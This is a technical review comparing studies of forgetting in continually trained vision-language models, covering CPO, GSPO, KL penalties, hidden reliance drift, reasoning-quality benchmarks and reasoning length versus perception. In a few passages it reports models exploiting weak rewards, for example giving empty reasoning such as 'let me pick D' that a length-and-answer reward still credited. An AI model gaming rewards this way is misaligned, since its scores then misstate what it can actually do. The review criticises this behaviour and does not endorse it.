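Some of the medical test questions may also closely resemble training questions. After training on 1,400 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model's test score rose from 62.5% to 100% with either full supervised fine-tuning or LoRA. A perfect score on clinical pictures after so little training suggests this resemblance. Luo and colleagues split the questions at random, so one question about an image could be in the training set and another in the test set. Some of the later "forgetting" on this task could then be the loss of memorised answers.

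The table gives mean accuracy over the five tasks for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent. The last column is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points.

| Method | Form of answer | Just after each task | End of the sequence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | Direct | 60.50 | 43.99 | −16.51 |
| LoRA, supervised | Direct | 70.36 | 62.97 | −7.39 |
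| O-LoRA, supervised | Direct | 67.15 | 61.45 | −5.70 |
| SEFE, supervised | Direct | 70.79 | 66.82 | −3.97 |
| KeepLoRA, supervised | Direct | 73.90 | 69.45 | −4.45 |
| GRPO without the KL term | Reasoning first | 64.99 | 50.72 | −14.27 |
| GSPO | Reasoning first | 76.48 | 61.79 | −14.69 |
| CPO | Reasoning first | 74.80 | 75.46 | +0.66 |

CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) is Luo and colleagues' own method. They claim in their abstract that it "reduces forgetting by 13.7%", but this figure is the gap between the final accuracies of CPO and GSPO. When forgetting is measured as the change in accuracy from just after each task to the end of training, the two methods differ by 15.4 points.

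GSPO caused almost as much forgetting as full supervised fine-tuning, and most of the forgetting under GSPO happened while the model was learning the puzzles. During that stage, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.2% on navigation and from 67.9% to 56.2% on mathematics.

Sample answers from the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the reward contributed to the problem. The reward depended on the final choice and a minimum length, so an empty argument received the same reward as a sound one. In one answer after the puzzle stage, the model chose correctly, but its reasoning ended with "Assuming D is a logical arrangement, let me pick D." After the last stage, similar phrases about "logical" answers appeared in its replies on every task.

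One of those tasks asks for a circle with its centre on the line $x=2$, passing through the point $(0,-2)$ and its mirror image across $y=-3$. Right after the mathematics stage, the model placed the centre at $(2,-3)$ and calculated the squared radius as $2^2+1^2=5$. At the end of the sequence, it still reflected the point correctly and gave the right centre, but it skipped the distance calculation and wrote a radius of 1. This error came more from an unfinished calculation than from lost knowledge of geometry. On a navigation example, however, the model made a perception error, mistaking a 4 × 4 grid for a 3 × 3 one. Four chosen examples can't show which kind of error was more common.

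### What the KL term leaves unprotected

GRPO computes its KL penalty on questions from the task the model is currently learning. If that task is reading charts, the penalty keeps the model's answers about charts close to those of the reference model, but an update could change every answer about mazes without adding to the penalty. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty protects an old task only if the old task's questions resemble the new ones.

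They prove a bound that uses the old task's questions instead. Let $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ be the average reward on the old task before the new training and $\eta(\pi)$ the average afterwards. Then

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token along answers written by the old model.

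With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. At 0.01 the bound is 100 points, the largest loss possible. Long chains of thought weaken the guarantee further. The bound shows that a model which hardly changes its answers to old questions cannot forget much, but a large change need not cause forgetting, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues found.

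The ordinary KL term reduced forgetting when Luo and colleagues tested it with GRPO on the two smaller models, although they conclude that it does not do so effectively. With the term, the drop shrank from 11.5 points to 4.1 in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 10.5 to 5.7 in the 4-billion-parameter model. But the models also learned less, so their final accuracy was about the same as without the term.

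They also incorrectly say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit GRPO's KL penalty for the lower forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty and found that reinforcement learning still stayed close to the original model. Lai and colleagues removed the penalty too, and average accuracy over their seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%. Those runs were unstable, though, and the later tasks needed several restarts from earlier checkpoints. When the model reasoned first, its POPE score was 74.2% without the penalty and 88.5% with it, so the penalty may have prevented damage that the task average didn't show.

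### How CPO protects old tasks

Because developers often cannot keep old data, CPO tries to limit changes on old questions without using them. After each task, it compares every weight with its value before that task and adds the 10% that moved furthest to a protected set. While learning the next task, it adds a penalty to the GSPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|.$$

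Here $S$ is the protected set, $n$ is its size, $\tilde\theta_k$ is the value of weight $k$ when the new task began, and $\lambda$ is 100. The first task has no protected weights, so CPO starts out the same as GSPO. By the fifth task, the set can contain up to 40% of the weights.

The justification begins with an approximation for small changes,

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

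where $F_k$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's old answers are to weight $k$. This already ignores interactions between weights. Computing $F_k$ would require old questions, so Luo and colleagues use the distance a weight moved as a stand-in. They show that the expected squared movement is proportional to $F_k$ times a factor that can differ between weights, so the two rankings agree if that factor is roughly constant. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight and would weaken the link.

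Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment gives a further reason for doubt. They measured the change in weights, weighted by Fisher information from the old task, and found that it accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. When Luo and colleagues replaced CPO's penalty with the squared penalty suggested by the derivation, the 2-billion-parameter model's final accuracy fell by 23%. CPO may succeed mainly because it keeps many weights almost fixed, whether or not it has identified the ones that matter most to old answers.

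CPO did succeed on the largest model, where the navigation score ended at 91.0%, against 44.7% with GSPO. But it learned the puzzles more slowly, scoring 73.0% just after training, against 88.0% for GSPO. CPO was less effective on the 2-billion-parameter model, where mean accuracy fell from 68.3% to 57.8% by the end of the sequence.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether a method uses reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning does not fully explain its results on MRCL. On the largest model, the supervised methods LoRA, SEFE and KeepLoRA all ended with higher scores than GSPO (several of the researchers who developed CPO also developed KeepLoRA). These three methods restrict how the weights change, whereas GSPO and full supervised fine-tuning do not. Adding CPO's penalty to supervised fine-tuning, or running GSPO with LoRA, would have shown how much the training method and the weight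 restriction each contribute.

The answer format also differed, since the supervised models were trained and tested on direct answers while the reinforcement-trained models reasoned first. This affects both how much a model can learn and what it can lose. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved none of the navigation problems with direct answers and 25.6% with reasoning, but on the medical questions it scored 62.5% with direct answers and 51.3% with reasoning. Reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, as the circle example shows. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions would have made the comparison fairer.

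Full supervised fine-tuning may have done unusually badly on the largest model because the puzzle stage failed. The model scored only 35.5% on the puzzles right after training on them, while the smallest model reached 92.3% with the same method. During that stage, the largest model's medical score fell from 99.3% to 39.7%, then recovered to 79.8% during training on charts. It had kept much of the medical ability it seemed to have lost, as in Zhu and colleagues' counting task. Luo and colleagues don't report their learning rates, so it is unclear whether too high a rate caused the failure.

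Lai and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on three older tasks. Forgetting averaged 0.2 points with GRPO and 7.1 with supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO's result barely changed when they reversed the order of the tasks. Luo and colleagues, whose results differed, would attribute the difference to the age of the datasets. However, Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw puzzles were just as unfamiliar to their models, which initially scored zero on them, and GRPO still did almost no damage to the models' other abilities.

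The KL term may partly explain the difference in results. Both earlier studies used it in their main runs, while Luo and colleagues left it out when training the 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Lai and colleagues' runs without the term were unstable, which suggests that omitting it can destabilize training on a long sequence of tasks. Luo and colleagues also tested only one task order, and placing the puzzles elsewhere in the sequence might have changed the amount of forgetting.

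### Gains over a low starting score

Luo and colleagues also measured the models' scores on eleven general benchmarks after the whole sequence. The average for the 8-billion-parameter model started at 59.7% and fell to 52.5% with GSPO but rose to 66.7% with CPO. They describe the seven-point rise as an improvement in the model's pretrained abilities.

The starting scores look too low to support this. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion-parameter one on six of the eleven tests, including POPE, where it scored 76.7% against 87.2%. It also scored 55.9% on MMStar, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 62.8% for the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL. On DocVQA it scored 68.2% against Qwen2.5-VL's 94.4%, though the two studies may have scored that test differently. Luo and colleagues' prompts or answer-checking probably caused some of the original model's correct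 answers to be marked wrong.

If so, CPO may have gained points by teaching the model to answer in a form that the checking program accepted. GSPO's real losses could also be larger than the table shows, because it was compared with the same low baseline. The smallest model's average instead fell with CPO, from 50.1% to 46.9%, slightly below its 48.0% after supervised fine-tuning with LoRA.

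## Correct answers with weaker use of the image

A test that scores only final answers gives full credit to a lucky guess, even when the reasoning ends in "let me pick D", as in one of Luo and colleagues' examples. Further training can therefore weaken a model's use of images without lowering its accuracy.

Suppose a bar chart shows a company's sales from 2019 to 2023, with the tallest bar for 2023, and the question is "In which year were sales highest?" A model that compares the bars will answer 2023. After training on other tasks, the same model might answer 2023 only because sales in its training data usually grew over time. Both versions get the same score on this chart, but the second would fail if the tallest bar were for 2021.

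*Re-evaluating Continual VQA* (2026) argues that existing tests of continual learning let models score well by guessing. When several tasks share the same set of answers, a model can memorise them, which inflates its accuracy and makes forgetting look smaller than it is. The mix of answers within each task is also fixed, so a model can score higher by favouring the common ones.

### Hiding one source of evidence at a time

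In July 2026, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, measured what a model's answers depend on. They divided each input into channels, such as the picture, the wording of the question, the text recognised in the image and the elements of a chart. They then hid one channel at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the correct answer $y$:

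$$s_m=\max\big(0,\ \ell(y\mid\tau_m(x))-\ell(y\mid x)\big),\qquad q_m=\frac{s_m}{\sum_n s_n}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the correct answer, $\tau_m(x)$ is the input with channel $m$ hidden, and $q_m$ is that channel's share of the total effect.

In the sales example, suppose the original model gives "2023" a probability of 0.8. This falls to 0.2 with the bars hidden and to 0.4 with the key words of the question hidden. The effects are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the bars account for two-thirds of the total. After further training, the model still gives "2023" a probability of 0.8, but this falls to 0.4 without the bars and to 0.2 without the key words. The bars' share has dropped to one-third, so the model now depends mainly on the question for the same answer.

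Chen and colleagues call such a change hidden forgetting. In a pilot study, they counted a result as hidden drift if accuracy fell by at most 2% while the shares changed by at least 0.20 in total. In the sales example, the shares change by 0.67. The models learned eight tasks in turn, starting with science questions and questions about photographs and moving on to text in images, charts and scanned documents.

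They compared ordinary LoRA training with distillation, the output penalty used in learning without forgetting. Distillation reduced the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 2.72% to 1.57%, but 66.3% of its results counted as hidden drift, compared with 14.4% for ordinary LoRA. A result can count as hidden only if the model keeps its accuracy, so a method that preserves more answers can have more hidden drift even if it changes the use of evidence no more than another method. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that distillation harms grounding.

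The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and InternVL-Chat (7 billion). Their measure was similar but also included changes in the model's whole output distribution. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on the same eight tasks. RCL is Chen and colleagues' own method. The "changed main channel" column covers only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after later training.

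| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) | Changed main channel (%) | Hidden forgetting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 50.9 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
| O-LoRA | 54.3 | 12.6 | 33.9 | 46.7 |
| SEFE | 59.4 | 8.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| RCL | 64.1 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 12.9 |

When the model was trained with learning without forgetting, more than a third of the preserved correct answers came to depend mainly on a different channel. Not all of these changes are damage. If two channels contribute 51% and 49%, a tiny shift can change which contributes more. Greater use of text may also be appropriate when a model has just learned to read text in images. The channels overlap, so if the program removes the recognised text but leaves the picture, the model may still be able to read the same words there. The test can therefore underestimate how much the model depends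 on text.

### The proposed remedy

RCL (reliance-constrained continual learning) keeps a frozen copy of the previous model while the current one learns a new task. It hides the same channels from both models and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their shares. It also uses distillation and penalises changes to the trained weights. RCL stores no old examples and needs no extra computation to answer questions, but training takes 56% more computation.

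RCL's low rate of hidden forgetting is unsurprising, because the method trains the model to keep these shares stable. Accuracy is a more independent measure, but most of RCL's advantage there seems to come from something other than the penalty on evidence use. Without that penalty, RCL consists of distillation and a weight penalty, much like learning without forgetting. This reduced version scored 62.4% on CoIN, an existing sequence of visual tasks, compared with 65.0% for the full method and only 30.4% for learning without forgetting. Better training settings may explain the gap between the reduced version and learning without forgetting. The weight penalty can't explain it, since removing that penalty from the full method lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

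RCL also computes its penalty only on the new task's data. As with GRPO's KL term, a model could therefore change how it uses evidence on old questions without increasing the penalty.

Two results in the preprint are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues report that distillation lowered the average drop in accuracy to 1.82% on their eight tasks, but learning without forgetting, which is also a form of distillation, lost 16.5 points on the same tasks. The two averages are calculated differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The appendix also contains several paragraphs about an unrelated method called FedSO. The results need to be replicated independently before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

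### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Researchers can also look for damage by scoring the model's written reasoning. *MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) draws about 70,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering seven tasks in six domains: mathematics (with and without images), economics, science, medicine, art and reading text in images. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning used for training.

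A judge model rates each chain of thought from 0 to 100 on its logic, its domain knowledge and, for tasks with images, its fidelity to the image. The reasoning score is the average of these ratings. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, using GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses.

The judge's rank correlation with human ratings on 630 examples was 0.73–0.78, depending on which model had written the responses, while three human raters had correlations of 0.85–0.88 with one another. A larger judge without the special training reached 0.67–0.80 and did slightly better than the trained one on LLaVA's responses. The trained judge belongs to the same family as one of the two models it evaluated, so it may miss visual mistakes that it and that model both tend to make.

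The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on each task changed between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. Science came last, so no later training could cause forgetting.

| Task | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, text only | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Art | −18.4 | −8.2 |
| Mathematics with images | −11.6 | −4.0 |
| Economics, text only | −7.7 | −1.5 |
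| Medicine | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Reading text in images | −6.3 | −2.6 |

On average, answer accuracy fell by 7.5 points and reasoning scores fell by 3.3. The paper prints 6.43 and 3.74, which don't match its formula. With the tasks in reverse order, the losses were 6.2 and 4.1. The printed reasoning scores for LLaVA-1.5 after ordinary fine-tuning can't be compared this way, because six of the seven are copies of Qwen's answer accuracies from another table.

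Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning often resists forgetting better than answers do. Their tests compare how far each score fell by the end, so they can't show which began to fall first. The scales also differ, since an economics answer is either right or wrong, while a partly correct chain of thought can still score 50. For art, the answer score measures word overlap with a reference, so a correct answer in different words loses points, and a change in wording could explain some of the 18-point drop.

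The pattern also reversed with some methods. LLaVA-1.5 lost 13.2 points in reasoning and 10.0 in answers when it learned the tasks with Learning without Forgetting. Qwen lost 5.4 points in reasoning and 3.4 in answers with MAS, a method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks.

To find out what drives the loss of accuracy, Guo and colleagues ran a regression on the judge's separate ratings. Loss of domain knowledge had the largest standardised coefficient, 1.87, but the next largest was close, at 1.74. Standardised coefficients above 1 usually mean that the ratings rise and fall together, in which case a regression can't reliably separate their effects. So the result is weak evidence that forgetting is mainly a loss of knowledge.

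A high score for reasoning also does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw experiment, a model learned to solve the puzzles from reasoning that mostly led to other answers. A more direct test would change one step in the reasoning, such as a count of the people in the picture, and check whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way.

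Guo and colleagues also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen. Answer scores fell by 7.4 points after supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 points after GRPO with the KL term, and 12.5 points after GRPO without it. However, the model trained with GRPO and the KL term also learned less. It scored 71.9% just after the text-only mathematics stage, while the supervised model scored 97.5%.

### Abilities lost while learning to reason

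Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer in the required format, often on mathematics problems. This reward does not require the model to keep its other visual skills. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six tests, including visual recognition, reading text and handling distorted images, to compare publicly available reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models generally did worse. One exception was MiMo-VL, whose developers had rewarded a wider range of abilities.

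Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, with and without replay. The replayed examples involved locating described objects and reading text. The table shows results, in per cent, for six of their nine tests. LISA requires the model to mark out an object, and VizWiz contains questions about photographs taken by blind people. RECAP, their own method, combines replay with changing weights for the different rewards.

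| Test | Original | Reasoning data only | Replay, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| MMBench | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| VizWiz | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 34.2 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the model's score on LISA by 7.6 points and on OCRBench v2 by about one. Scores on the other seven tests rose, including an 11.6-point gain on VizWiz. The experiment shows a clear loss in one visual skill, but it doesn't support the broader claim that reasoning training makes a model forget its general abilities.

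Some of the gains may also come from better formatting. In a smaller experiment, the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.2% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would do much better, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. RECAP raised this score to 71.6%, and much of the improvement probably came from learning to state a choice. Failing to state a choice probably also explains why Vision-R1, an existing reasoning model, scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about science diagrams.

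### How RECAP sets its weights

RECAP treats each reward or loss as a separate objective. For objective $k$, it compares the average loss in the last few training steps, $\mu_k$, with the average in the steps before them, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates, $\sigma_k$. The weight is

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},$$

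where $K$ is the number of objectives. An objective gets more weight if its loss is falling quickly or fluctuating, and less once it has settled. The temperature $T$ controls how much the weights can differ, and Phan and colleagues set it to 5.

This setting keeps the weights close to equal. Once the model has learned the answer format, the format objective has a score of about 1. The accuracy objective fluctuates more, which adds about 0.3 to its score. Its weight is then $\exp(0.3/5)\approx1.06$ times the format objective's weight. The weights can differ more early in training, when the model is quickly learning the format.

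Yet RECAP beat replay with equal weights on all nine tests, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Such a large effect from such small differences in weight is surprising, and chance variation between training runs may account for part of the gain. The evidence for replay itself is stronger, because replay with equal weights was enough to prevent the loss on LISA.

### When longer reasoning makes perception worse

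Another experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests that some visual tasks don't need written reasoning. They rewarded the model for reasoning before it marked out an object, but during training this reasoning shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen, and often to almost nothing.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing*, studied the effect of length more directly. They first compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL each was trained from, using five tests of perception and hallucination, and all eight did worse. Models trained only by reinforcement learning generally declined less than those that had supervised fine-tuning first. In one example, OpenVLThinker, which had both kinds of training, wrote a long argument and wrongly concluded that a shoe was already tied. Ocean-R1, trained only by reinforcement learning, wrote less and avoided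 the mistake.

The models also differed in their training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the length within the same model. One of their methods compares the model's internal vectors during long and short responses and adds part of the difference:

$$S'=S+\alpha\,(\bar S_{\text{long}}-\bar S_{\text{short}}).$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the reasoning longer and a negative one makes it shorter. The experiments also included limiting the number of tokens and adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

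Accuracy usually rose and then fell as responses got longer. It tended to peak at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematics tests. This supports the idea that too much reasoning can harm perception, but the vector method may change more than length. Models tend to write longer responses to harder questions, so the added vector could also carry information about difficulty or uncertainty.

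### What attention to the image can show

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to reduced attention to the image. In the reasoning models, image tokens received a smaller share of attention than in the original models, and the share fell further as the reasoning got longer.

Part of this fall occurs because the attention weights at each step add up to 1, so each new token leaves less attention for the others. If a model spread its attention equally over 576 image tokens and 100 other tokens, the image would receive 85%. After another 300 tokens of reasoning, the image would receive 59%, even with attention still spread equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of attention going to the instructions rose.

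A model can also pay less attention to the image without its answer depending less on it. Once it has written "there are four people", it can use that sentence for later arithmetic without going back to the picture. Conversely, a model can attend to an image region that doesn't affect its answer. Hiding parts of the image, as Chen and colleagues do, tests the dependence more directly, although the altered image may be unlike those the model was trained on.

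### A single score for reasoning and perception

To compare models across different lengths, Liu and colleagues introduced RH-AUC. They measure reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$ at several lengths, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by $R$, and calculate the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_i\frac{R_{i+1}-R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1}+H_i).$$

If perception falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as reasoning rises from 0 to 1, the score is 0.5. A higher score means perception declines less as reasoning improves. The nine models in the paper's table scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing perception.

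The rescaling can hide how accurate a model is. ThinkLite-VL-7B scored 63.3% on perception and 50.4% on reasoning, while the smaller Ocean-R1-3B scored 52.8% and 45.6%. ThinkLite was better at both but had a slightly lower RH-AUC, 0.52 against 0.53. RH-AUC describes how the two abilities trade off, so it is of little help in choosing a model.

### When reasoning helps perception

Liu and colleagues' own results show that more reasoning can also improve perception. When they kept the reasoning format but left out the reasoning, accuracy fell on both perception and reasoning tests. A moderate amount of reasoning worked better than none. But all their models were trained to reason before answering, so an empty chain of thought may have lowered accuracy partly because it differed from their training.

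Other experiments also found improvements on visual tasks. Step-by-step reasoning helped LLaVA-1.5 identify flowers. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved card recognition, though their reward also penalised misread cards. Phan and colleagues found that training on reasoning alone improved results on VizWiz and MMBench, both of which depend partly on perception.

The kind of visual task may explain some of the disagreement. Reasoning could help a model compare the petals of two similar flowers, but it would help less when the question is whether a wall is grey. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model correctly found a grey wall after reasoning of normal length but got the answer wrong when they made it reason for longer.
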